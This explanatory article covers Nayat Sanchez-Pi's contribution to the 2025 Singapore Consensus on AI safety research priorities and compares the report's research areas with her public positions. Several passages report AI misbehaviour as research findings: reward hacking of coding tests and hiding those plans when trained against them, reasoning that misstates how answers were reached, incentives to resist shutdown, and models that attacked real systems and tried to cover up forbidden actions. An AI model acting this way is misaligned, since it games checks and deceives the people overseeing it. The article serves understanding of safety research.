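# Nayat Sanchez-Pi and the 2025 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities

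## Nayat Sanchez-Pi and the April 2025 meeting in Singapore

Nayat Sanchez-Pi is a Cuban-born computer scientist who runs the Chilean centre of the French research institute Inria. In 2025 she was one of just over a hundred contributors to the Singapore Consensus, a report on which technical problems AI safety research should tackle. She earned her first degree in computer science at the University of Havana and her doctorate in artificial intelligence at Carlos III University of Madrid, where she was also a professor from 2005 to 2012. She then moved to Rio de Janeiro. According to Inria Chile's *Nayat Sanchez-Pi*, she spent three years there as scientific director of an institute for logic and the philosophy of science, leading projects for the oil company Petrobras, and was an associate professor of artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction at the state university from 2015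 to 2019. Inria's chief executive appointed her director in Chile on 1 September 2018, before her university post ended. Her employer lists her research interests as machine learning, the internet of things, ambient intelligence (surroundings that sense and respond to the people in them) and human-computer interaction. The list does not include AI safety, though the United Nations, in its biography of her, calls her an expert in responsible AI and notes that she sits on several international expert groups.

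Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology, works closely with the French state, including the defence and interior ministries. According to Inria Chile, Inria belongs to INESIA, a French institute created in 2025 to evaluate AI and its security. Sanchez-Pi also directs a Franco-Chilean centre on AI, so she came to Singapore with three affiliations, two of them tied to Chile.

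### The meeting of 26 April 2025

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency, organised the meeting with support from the country's digital ministry. It was the second Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) and was also called the "International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety". The first conference, in December 2023, had produced twelve questions about the future of AI. According to SCAI, the 2025 discussions built on those questions and on the International AI Safety Report, a research survey that the British government had published.

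Two different explanations have been given for the timing of the Singapore meeting. One comes from Davies (2025), whose Euronews article *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* presents the meeting as a follow-up to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a joint declaration on AI. According to Davies, the next summit, in India, was a year away, and Singapore's government preferred not to wait. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped to plan the meeting, told Euronews that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

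The other explanation comes from the host. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) argued that the science of AI safety is still in its early stages, unlike the science behind aviation or healthcare regulation, and that important research often fails to reach policymakers. She wanted the participants to draw up a research roadmap, which she hoped would feed into a meeting of digital ministers a month later. The timing was also practical because some 8,500 people were in Singapore that week for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, including many of the right researchers. Teo did not give the Paris summit as a motive and mentioned it only as the place where the International AI Safety Report was launched. The link to Paris is plausible, but it is Tegmark's and Davies's interpretation.

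The host university's programme, ENS-PSL's *Franco-Chilean Center on AI*, lists an official side event of the Paris summit on 11 February about the centre Sanchez-Pi directs. ENS-PSL's *Nayat Sánchez-Pi* lists her among the speakers.

More than a hundred people attended the meeting in Singapore; the participant list on the conference website has 111 entries (SCAI, 2025). OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all sent staff. Tegmark said these competitors were willing to meet because they wanted to share their safety concerns and "don't have to share their secret sauce". The contributor list in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows who else was there. It includes people from Microsoft Research and xAI, the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea, the EU's AI Office, the OECD, many non-profit groups, and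 universities, with Tsinghua and MIT well represented. Sanchez-Pi is the only contributor listed with a Latin American institution.

The programme from SCAI (2025) opens with a keynote by Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report. Three sessions follow, on developing safe systems, assessing risk and controlling AI after its release, with an hour of smaller group discussions after lunch. The three sessions total four hours, enough for each of the 111 people on the list to speak for a little over two minutes. Bengio is the only speaker named, so the programme doesn't show whether Sanchez-Pi spoke in a session or which group discussion she joined.

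### Which eleven countries?

Song and colleagues put the number of countries at eleven but do not name them. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article about the meeting by IMDA officials on the OECD's AI website, gives the same figure and also omits the names. Whether Chile was one of the eleven must therefore be inferred from the affiliations, which do not quite settle it.

Contributors came from institutions in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Singapore, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France and Australia. Another contributor works for a "Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate", which appears to be the Dutch ministry of that name, so the Netherlands would be the tenth country. The eleventh could be Chile, but it could also be the European Union, whose AI Office sent someone. Davies writes of "11 countries, including the US, China, and the EU". If the organisers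 also counted the EU as a country, they could have reached eleven without Chile.

Chile may well have been one of the eleven countries, but nobody has published the list that would confirm it. On the conference website, SCAI's *Nayat SANCHEZ-PI* (2025) lists her as director of "Inria / Inria Chile / Binational Center on AI (France–Chile)", which an organiser could have counted under France, Chile or both. The participant list gives a country for some people (a Tsinghua researcher has "China" after the name) but not for others, such as a researcher from MIT, so it does not look like the basis of an official count.

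### How the text came about

Most of the 2025 report's framework predates the meeting. An Expert Planning Committee of eight wrote the first version, called a consultation draft. The members were Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Montreal institute Mila, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Tegmark.

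Their main source was the International AI Safety Report, which goes back to the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, says the summit series set up a panel to write the report and make the science of risk from the most advanced AI more rigorous. Song and colleagues count 33 governments backing the report. It surveys what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of AI, and the Singapore document was meant to add a list of what they should study next. In the updated edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call the Singapore text an "agenda-focused complement" to the survey.

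The committee could also draw on existing agendas. Song and colleagues name thirteen, including research priorities from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, guidance from the American standards agency NIST, a list from Britain's AI safety institute, and several academic reviews. Merging them was awkward because different authors define the same words differently and divide up the field in different ways. The drafters therefore included a glossary of how they use each term, and stated that they were not claiming their definitions are better than others.

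The Singapore Consensus deals with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide range of tasks or that people can adapt to do so. These include chatbots built on language models, models that handle images, video, audio or robotic actions, and AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. The document covers only technical research on making such systems trustworthy and leaves out research on AI policy, while stressing that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. This scope limits what readers can infer about a contributor's opinions, because someone who cared mainly about regulation, or about access to AI in poorer countries, would have had little room to include those concerns.

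The organisers sent the consultation draft to all participants, who commented in writing and in person, and the draft went through several rounds of changes. Five writing coordinators worked on the text: Tegmark, Sören Mindermann of Mila and the International AI Safety Report, Stephen Casper of MIT, and Wan Sie Lee and Vanessa Wilfred of IMDA. Singapore published the result on 8 May 2025, twelve days after the meeting.

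The programme, which SCAI last updated on 24 April, two days before the meeting, already had three sessions matching the three areas of the finished report (risk assessment, development and control), though in a different order. The report's basic structure was therefore in place before the discussion in the room began. Participants could presumably still influence which topics were added or cut, how they were worded and what was stressed, and a written comment was probably more useful for that than two minutes at a microphone. This is an inference from the timetable. Neither the consultation draft nor the comments on it appear to be public, and only a comparison of the draft with the published version would show what the participants changed.

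The aim of the process also shaped what stayed in the report. On its page for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, SCAI describes that aim as demonstrating "substantial consensus" on important areas of research. Song and colleagues likewise describe the text as designed to bring together points of broad agreement. They mention no vote, formal sign-off or record of dissent, so readers of the published text can't tell whether the coordinators kept a passage that a participant had objected to.

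### What her name on the report proves

Sanchez-Pi is listed in the 2025 report under "Individual Contributors". She was not on the planning committee or a writing coordinator, so there is no basis for calling her an organiser or drafter of the document. Song and colleagues describe the people on the list as conference participants who contributed to the process. This is good evidence that she was in Singapore and took some part in the consultation, and the conference's page on her also supports her presence there. The listing doesn't show how much she contributed, because it would be the same whether she sent ten pages of comments or made one remark in a group discussion.

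According to a note beside the list, contributors' views are their own and do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations. Her entry therefore does not commit Inria to the report, still less the governments of France or Chile. It does link her personally to the report, more than if she had attended as a delegate with instructions.

Her name is also on the version posted in June 2025 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers. The citation for that version, Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, has 88 author entries for 86 people, because Lee and Wilfred each appear twice. This list is shorter than the earlier list of contributors and omits some people on it, including David Dalrymple of the British research agency ARIA and Erik Jones of Anthropic. There is no public explanation for the difference.

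Authorship is a somewhat stronger tie than being listed as a contributor, since by academic custom authors are responsible for the whole paper. It is reasonable to say that Sanchez-Pi put her name to the report's general position. But her place in the author order doesn't show her share of the work, because the eight planners come first, then the remaining writing coordinators, then everyone else in roughly alphabetical order. She appears between Reihaneh Rabbany and Sarah Schwettmann.

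Neither Sanchez-Pi nor Inria Chile appears to have made a public statement about the meeting. SCAI's page on her is a short biography with nothing about what she said there, and her United Nations biography, which covers her international roles at some length, doesn't mention Singapore. Inria Chile publishes news of the events it takes part in, and its items from the following weeks include a discussion of open-source AI in Chile, two days on Franco-Chilean scientific cooperation and a technology fair in Paris, but not the Singapore meeting. This is weak evidence about her views, since institutes leave many conferences out of their news. But a sentence such as "Sanchez-Pi called for better tests of dangerous capabilities" has no source, even though the report that carries her name does call for them.

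Sanchez-Pi is not listed as a contributor to the 2026 edition, in which Inria's contributor is Fabien Le Voyer.

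## What the 2025 report asks researchers to do

Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), the writing coordinators of the Singapore Consensus, argue that investment in safety research must accelerate to keep up with commercial AI development. Competition is quickly making general-purpose AI more capable and more autonomous, while the science of making it trustworthy does not yet cover all the risks. They expect more safety research to help adoption as well as safety, because people are more willing to use systems they trust, and companies keep more freedom to innovate when there is no public backlash. A reader can accept all of this without believing that AI threatens human survival, which probably made it easier to bring together staff from Meta and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose leaders warn of human extinction.

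The coordinators also argue that competitors can share part of the work. They call safety research an "area of mutual interest" when developers "would find it in their self-interest to share [it] widely". They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. Such knowledge gives neither company much of an edge, and an accident hurts everyone. AI rivals might agree on risk thresholds, meaning test results that oblige a developer to act, such as a finding that a system could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks. They might also jointly collect reports of serious incidents. A company or country that finds that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse might warn the others so that they can prepare.

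The Singapore Consensus calls for more reliable ways to elicit harmful capabilities during testing, since a test can't measure a capability it fails to bring out. It also cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share. These are largely the same methods, so rivals may have to do some of the highest-priority research separately.

The aviation comparison is also incomplete, because governments require companies to report air accidents and governments appoint investigators to examine them, whereas the 2025 text leaves policy research aside and relies on voluntary sharing. An AI company that discloses a serious failure may face lawsuits and bad publicity that its competitors avoid by staying silent. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues claim more modestly that developers face "minimal downside risks" in collaborating on such research.

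The report's three research areas follow the principle of defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that if one fails, another can still prevent harm. If testers miss a dangerous ability, the model may still have been trained to refuse harmful requests, and if it fails to refuse, a monitor may still block its answer. This works best when the layers fail for different reasons, because a weakness shared by the tests and the monitor could defeat both at once.

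### Risk assessment

Risk assessment estimates how severe a harm could be and how likely it is. Companies and regulators already base decisions about releasing AI systems on such assessments, but the available methods are weak. Benchmarks, which are standardised tests, miss much of the complexity of real use. Tests of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple choices in experimental design. Developers can also game a test they know, so evaluators have to keep their materials secure and up to date.

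Testers need to know both what a system can do and how likely it is to do it. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that people often discover unexpected ones after release. A test that finds a dangerous capability is therefore much stronger evidence than one that finds none.

Outside evaluators may also need access to a company's most valuable property to test a model thoroughly. The ideal in the Singapore Consensus is a double-blind arrangement. The evaluator could not directly access the model's parameters (the numbers set by training), which guards against theft, and the developer would not know exactly which tests the evaluator ran, which makes it harder to prepare the model for them. Researchers know that secure arrangements are possible, but they still have to work out how much access each kind of evaluation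 needs and build efficient infrastructure for it. Because even a good audit achieves little if nobody acts on it, the Singapore Consensus extends assessment to the company itself, including whether staff have a way to report worrying results to senior managers.

Precautions against harms that have not happened yet may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". The Singapore Consensus recommends addressing it with techniques from nuclear safety and aviation, such as scenario planning and probabilistic risk assessment. Developers could then combine the results with other evidence in a "safety case", a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.

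When researchers can run an experiment, one option is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task, such as carrying out a cyberattack, with and without access to an AI system. Some AI companies have used these studies to test whether language models make people better at planning biological attacks.

An invented example shows why the size of such a study matters. Suppose a company has decided not to release any model that raises people's success rate on a harmful task by 15 percentage points or more. Researchers ask 100 people to attempt a safe substitute for the task without the model and another 100 to attempt it with the model. The success rates are 20% without AI and 30% with it, a difference of 10 points. The standard error of that difference, a measure of how far chance alone might shift it, is

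√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.061, or 6.1 points.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so here it runs from about −2 to 22 points. That range includes both no help at all and help well above the threshold, so the result doesn't show whether the model crosses the threshold.

With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the standard error falls to about 1.9 points and the interval runs from about 6 to 14 points. The model clearly helps, but by less than 15 points. At these success rates, the company would need roughly 570 people per group to bring the top of the interval below the threshold, which is a lot to recruit for a demanding task.

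Larger groups reduce only random error. The Singapore Consensus is more broadly concerned with metrology, the science of measurement, which researchers have only recently begun to apply to AI risk. It calls for precise, repeatable measurements and distinguishes three ways a test can mislead. The test may reward skill at taking tests (weak internal validity), its results may not carry over to real use (weak external validity), or it may fail to capture an abstract concept such as deception (weak construct validity). In the invented study, even 10,000 participants would not help if the substitute task had little in common with a real attack.

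Better measurement is also commercially attractive because it reduces the need for large safety margins. A cautious company would need to plan for an uplift of 22 points after the smaller study, but only 14 after the larger one. The insurance industry's methods for quantifying risk work best for harms with a price and can miss harms that arise when several risks interact.

Loss of control is the hardest risk on the list to measure. It means that advanced AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. People might cede control passively, or systems might actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. The Singapore Consensus quotes the International AI Safety Report, according to which experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities but disagreed widely about the next several years. Some considered loss of control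 implausible and others considered it likely. The Singapore Consensus takes no position on the probability, but proposes narrowing the disagreement by estimating how likely each of the most promising control methods is to succeed.

### Development

The second area takes its structure from safety engineering. Specification means defining how a system should behave. Validation checks whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification.

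A system can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose developers specify that users should approve of a chatbot's answers. Training for approval can teach the chatbot to pander to each user's opinions. It may then pass verification, because users do approve, but fail validation, because the developers wanted it to be useful, not to flatter users.

The same gap between a measure and its purpose causes reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. Tegmark and colleagues describe an AI system that looked for flaws in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to disguise them, and the reward hacking continued.

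Better specifications are hard to write because people's preferences change and sometimes contradict each other. In one approach, called assistance games, the system treats its user's goals as uncertain and learns about them as it acts. Disagreement between people is even harder to handle. The Singapore Consensus describes it as impossible to eliminate and suggests adapting accepted procedures such as voting. Many definitions of "alignment" refer to an AI's goals and values, but scientists largely don't know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, so in practice most researchers work on making AI behave as intended.

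Engineers then have to build the system, and at this stage the Singapore Consensus is most pessimistic about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and close accounts, but it can't do either for copies of published weights that other people run. Safeguards inside the model therefore have to withstand deliberate tampering, and a few dozen steps of further training are often enough to undo current ones. The Singapore Consensus calls for research on more durable safeguards, including changes to how developers train models, and for better ways to track open models after release.

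A more radical proposal is to leave dangerous combinations of abilities out of a system. The Singapore Consensus describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is highly intelligent in one narrow field but has no autonomy or generality. It is easy to control, as is a robotic lawnmower, which is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. A system with all three properties is the hardest to control, so researchers could try to build systems that act little on their own, lack knowledge of risky subjects, or have limited ability within a field.

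This idea is technically appealing but conflicts with commercial incentives. Tegmark and colleagues note that building more powerful agents is a core focus of AI developers, and a more capable agent generally needs more of all three properties. A company would have to give up some of what it is trying to sell, unless narrower systems turned out to be good enough for most customers. The 2025 text contains no estimate of that cost.

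Verification ranges from mathematical proof to attempts to make a system fail. Testing a system in isolation can miss failures that appear only when systems interact. For instance, a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. Researchers can also build "model organisms", AI systems with a planted fault, to see whether a safety method detects it, much as medical researchers test treatments on mice with an induced disease.

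Formal verification offers a complete guarantee, but only under stated assumptions. One way to use it is to extract what a model has learned and turn it into code that a computer can check. This suits some kinds of knowledge better than others. A physicist can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one they use to recognise their mother. The Singapore Consensus expresses hope for assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but acknowledges that present methods can't provide strong ones for frontier AI systems.

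### Control after release

Control means monitoring a system after development and intervening when necessary. Providers can watch for misuse by customers and check the system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity. If something goes wrong, they may need to replace the system's decision with a safe one or shut it down. Even an off-switch requires research, because a system may run on many machines at once, and something else has to take over any critical task, such as driving, when it stops.

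An AI agent that pursues a goal may have an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Research on "corrigibility" studies how to build powerful agents that let an authorised person change their goals or switch them off. Research on "scalable oversight" studies how less capable overseers can supervise more capable systems, for example by having two strong systems debate each other. The Singapore Consensus also cites Ashby's Law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller generally needs at least as much complexity as the thing it controls. If that holds for AI, there are limits to what human supervisors can manage even with AI assistance.

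Bengio and others have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probability that an agent's next action breaks a safety rule and block the action if the risk were too high. It would not pursue goals itself. This is one of several ambitious ideas in the 2025 report that come from the planners' own research. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark co-wrote the main paper behind the passages on guaranteed safety, and Tegmark co-wrote an MIT study of how reliably weaker systems can oversee stronger ones. Such overlap is unsurprising for a committee of prominent researchers, but it makes an idea's inclusion in the report only modest evidence of its standing in the field.

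The Singapore Consensus also covers research beyond individual AI systems. Watermarks and attached metadata can help people recognise AI-generated images and text. Neither is foolproof, but the Consensus compares them to fingerprints, which investigators still find useful. Tracking AI chips could show where someone might be using large amounts of computing power irresponsibly, and mechanisms built into the chips might help countries check each other's compliance with an agreement. AI agents might also need a way to prove their identity to online services, and logs of their actions would help investigators after an accident.

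The 2025 Singapore Consensus ends with a single paragraph on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm. It asks how to strengthen economic, biological and information security against disruption, and how organisations could coordinate quickly after an incident. Bengio and colleagues made resilience a fourth area in 2026.

The boundaries between the areas depend on what counts as "the system". The Singapore Consensus gives the example of a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons before they reach a language model. If the system is only the language model, the filter is an outside check and belongs to control. If the system includes the filter, building it is part of development. The caption containing this example mistakenly labels control as Area 2 and development as Area 1, but the text numbers them 3 and 2.

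An evaluator who treats the filter as part of the system will test the model and filter together and may report that the product is safe. That result is weak evidence that the model alone is safe, and the model alone is what people receive if the developer publishes its weights.

### Visible reasoning and interpretability in December 2026

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that reasoning for problems. The 2025 Singapore Consensus gives two reasons to doubt this safeguard. Models had presented a logical argument for an answer they had actually taken from a hint, and training against bad plans could teach a model to conceal them.

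Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, has since tracked how well such oversight works. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

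One of AISI's measures is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best figure for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The result doesn't show that models hide harmful plans in ordinary use, but it means a model can now do a good deal of thinking that doesn't appear in the written reasoning that monitors check. AISI still considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The trend weakens two layers of defence in depth at once, because researchers rely on written reasoning both to test models and to monitor them in use.

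Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could make up for some of this loss. The 2025 Singapore Consensus presents it as a possible way to find and alter the internal patterns that correspond to deception or malice. The report also says that interpretability methods should outperform "black-box" methods, which look only at a model's inputs and outputs.

Two leading teams have since moved away from complete explanation and towards that practical standard. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and other colleagues at Google DeepMind, described their team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, and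 it now concentrates more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason Lindsey gives is the decline of visible reasoning. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, which makes direct inspection of internal activity more urgent. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider those tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

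## Her public positions compared with the report

Sanchez-Pi could be called the Latin American contributor to the Singapore Consensus based on her affiliation, the only one listed that names an institution in the region. That institution, Inria Chile, is also French. Inria opened it in 2012 and has no other centre outside France. According to Inria Chile's *Chile participa en encuentro mundial de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), France supports the centre through Inria, and Chile does so through its national research agency.

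The list of contributors shows that one Latin American institution had someone at the meeting, but not that Sanchez-Pi was the only Latin American there, because it gives people's affiliations rather than their origins. Her own entry mentions France and Chile but not Cuba, where she was born, and a contributor listed under a British or American university could come from Peru or Mexico. She also had no mandate to speak for the region, since everyone contributed in an individual capacity.

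### The Franco-Chilean AI centre

On 22 and 23 May 2024, eleven months before the Singapore meeting, Sanchez-Pi took part in an AI safety working group at a Paris workshop that Inria hosted for the Global Partnership on AI. This intergovernmental body had 29 member countries at the time, including Argentina, Brazil and Mexico but not Chile. In Inria Chile's *Chile participates in global Artificial Intelligence meeting* (2024), she called safety one of several "tremendously relevant" topics and said that Chile, as a regional leader, had a lot to contribute. Her remark is about Chile's place in AI diplomacy and doesn't show which safety problems she thought most urgent.

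Her positions are more specific on the Franco-Chilean centre on AI, which she directs. France and Chile agreed to create it in November 2024. Inria Chile's *The Chilean Ministry of Science and Inria announce the creation* (2024) lists six areas of work: evaluation, generative AI, AI for science, "frugal" AI that runs on modest resources, innovation, and support for public policy. In Inria Chile's *International Cooperation for Public Interest AI* (2025), Aisén Etcheverry, then Chile's science minister, described the centre as a tool for Latin American and European scientists too.

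Inria Chile's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that Sanchez-Pi announced five priorities for the year at the launch in February 2025: a project on AI evaluation and security, a collection of high-quality data in languages that have little of it, a scheme for sharing computing infrastructure, research internships, and a Franco-Chilean AI summit. She presented the centre's six areas again in Chile on 15 and 16 April, ten days before the Singapore meeting. In Inria Chile's *Franco-Chilean Scientific and University Cooperation Days* (2025), she speaks of "serving as a bridge" between Europe and Latin America. Those remarks probably reflect her priorities when she received the consultation draft, but they don't show what she said about it.

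### Evaluation

Her work matches the 2025 report most closely on evaluation. The centre plans to work with INESIA, the French evaluation institute, on benchmarks and other tools to check whether AI systems are reliable, robust, transparent and secure against cyberattack. The Singapore Consensus also calls for better benchmarks and robustness tests. But evaluation was already central to the planners' framework, and Song and colleagues list another contributor, Agnes Delaborde, as affiliated with INESIA. The overlap therefore doesn't show that Sanchez-Pi shaped those passages.

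The emphasis also differs. A hospital or a tax office would want the centre's four qualities in any software it bought. The Singapore text covers these too, but gives more attention to two risks that the centre's announcement doesn't mention: that a model could help someone build a weapon, and that it could escape human control.

At a United Nations conference on open science in Tokyo in October 2025, Sanchez-Pi called for agreement on "red lines" against autonomous cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance, according to Inria Chile's *Bridging the AI Capacity Gap through Open Science and Open Source* (2025). Her red lines are prohibitions, whereas Song and colleagues use the phrase for the research task of defining technical limits that a test can detect. A prohibition on autonomous cyberattacks would be hard to enforce without such tests. The 2025 report has no passage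 on mass surveillance, which a test of the model alone can't detect because it depends on who uses the system and on whom.

Sanchez-Pi and the report differ more sharply on what auditors need to see. In Tokyo, she argued that effective regulation and evaluation are impossible while models remain opaque, and that auditing for bias and reliability requires access to code. In the double-blind audits described as ideal in the Singapore Consensus, evaluators would never handle the model's parameters directly. Song and colleagues admit that limited access often weakens verification, but believe that secure arrangements can still support a thorough audit. If so, a company could keep its model private and still satisfy an outside auditor, whereas Sanchez-Pi's position would require it to give up some of that secrecy.

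Inria Chile has since added research on reliability through RAISGATE, a Franco-Chilean project running to 2028 that models a defender who must anticipate attackers in changing conditions (Inria Chile, 2026). One planned use is to protect machine-learning systems from people who feed them malicious data, which fits the Singapore Consensus's coverage of robustness. Sanchez-Pi is not one of the project's coordinators.

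### Open weights

She and the 2025 report differ most on openness. In Tokyo, she argued that AI advanced quickly partly because researchers shared their work. In her view, a paper that describes a method without its code is "merely a recipe", since nobody can reproduce the result. Open science therefore depends on open-source software. She applied the same reasoning to model weights, since publishing them lets others build on models that would cost too much to train from scratch.

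She doesn't think openness is enough. She described a widening gap between people who can use open research and people who can't because they lack computing power or trained staff. As an example of a remedy, she gave scikit-learn, a machine-learning library from Inria that runs on ordinary personal computers.

The Singapore Consensus treats published model weights mainly as a safeguarding problem. It doesn't recommend against publication, but it says almost nothing about the benefits. Sanchez-Pi accepts that openness brings risks. She wants developers to document a model's known shortcomings and possible misuses, and she warned that people with legitimate aims can still cause harm. Her example was a biodiversity study that publishes animals' locations, which poachers then use to find them.

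Documentation helps inexperienced users avoid mistakes, but it does not stop someone from deliberately removing a model's safeguards, which is what worries Song and colleagues. Her own example also suggests a limit to openness, since the obvious way to protect the animals is to withhold or blur their locations. She did not say whether she would withhold the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Her red line on weapons of mass destruction suggests she might, but this is an inference.

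The two positions are compatible in one important respect. Safeguards that survived tampering would let developers publish weights with much less risk, so a supporter of open weights should want the research into them that the Singapore Consensus calls for.

Her positions and the report are harder to reconcile on distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Song and colleagues say the technique makes models efficient enough for devices with limited resources, which is close to what Sanchez-Pi means by frugal AI. They also want ways to detect and block unwanted distillation, because it can copy a closed model's abilities and help attackers. An effective block would stop poorly funded laboratories as well as criminals, but the only drawback of blocking they discuss is lost performance.

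### Computing, languages and inequality

The 2025 Singapore Consensus doesn't contain the phrases "Latin America" or "Global South". The word "capacity" appears only in the plural, in the note that contributors speak in their "individual capacities", and Chile appears only in Sanchez-Pi's affiliation. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the report is organized by technical problem and rarely discusses the needs of any particular region. It is more useful to check whether the subjects she raises appear under other names.

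Song and colleagues discuss computing power mostly as something to monitor. Their sentence on tracking AI chips also mentions allocating resources "to promote beneficial use", which is the closest they come to Sanchez-Pi's concern with sharing computers. Nogales (2026), in *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA*, reports that Chile leads the regional AI index for the fourth time, with 71.4 points, but has only 2.1% of the region's GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run. For researchers there, getting access to chips is a more immediate problem than tracking them.

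The Singapore Consensus mentions inequality once, in a list of effects that field tests might measure. The list also includes market concentration but not environmental damage, although Sanchez-Pi called the energy footprint of massive closed models "irresponsible". The report mentions languages once, saying that the "massively multilingual" nature of internet data makes harmful material harder to filter out. The Franco-Chilean centre, by contrast, wants to collect more data in languages that have too little.

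Song and colleagues give more space to conflicting preferences, but they don't discuss who would vote if developers used voting to settle disagreements among users. They warn that tests of a model's values are sensitive to experimental design, citing a study of cultural alignment, meaning how well a model reflects the values of a particular culture.

That warning is directly relevant to Inria Chile's recent work. In September 2026 Inria Chile announced LLACA, a Franco-Chilean initiative to evaluate and improve what language models know about societies and cultures, and invited people to a regional datathon on the subject. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) uses an open database to build tests of sociocultural bias and applies the method to Latin America. Some of its authors work at Inria Chile, but Sanchez-Pi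 is not one of them. Tests like these would fit within the Singapore text's first research area, but the text doesn't single them out as a priority.

### Military AI and binding rules

At the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025, Sanchez-Pi argued that the most urgent security challenge had become "cognitive warfare". According to Inria Chile's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), she meant attempts to manipulate people's judgement and spread distrust, as opposed to attacks on their networks. AI can help defenders detect such manipulation, but it can also help attackers exploit human biases. The Singapore Consensus overlaps with her position by including psychological manipulation among the dangerous capabilities that researchers should test for, but it doesn't discuss the use of manipulation in war.

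She also advised the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government set up. Inria Chile's account places her "among the Commissioners" but then describes her as a member of the expert advisory group, and *GC REAIM Expert*, a page from HCSS, the commission's secretariat, lists her as an expert. In September 2025 the commission recommended that states make a legally binding agreement to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. The nearest passage in the Singapore text, about people making the key choices in high-stakes decisions, suggests finding a numerical measure of how far a system is under its operators' meaningful control. Such a measure might help a treaty negotiator, but it wouldn't determine which decisions must be left to people.

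Support for public policy is one of the six areas of Sanchez-Pi's centre, and she closed her Tokyo remarks with a call for "binding global rules". The 2025 Singapore report excludes policy, so it neither supports nor contradicts that call, and her name on it doesn't mean she had settled for voluntary measures.

Technical and policy research overlap. The Singapore Consensus covers chip mechanisms that could help verify an international agreement, as well as research on how developers can make autonomous systems follow the law. It leaves out who should write the law, which uses to ban, and who should pay for computing in countries that have little of it. There was a practical case for leaving these questions out, since staff of rival companies and governments can agree on a list of experiments more easily than on a treaty. But countries without a leading AI developer probably have more to say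 about them than about how to train a frontier model.

### One seat among more than a hundred

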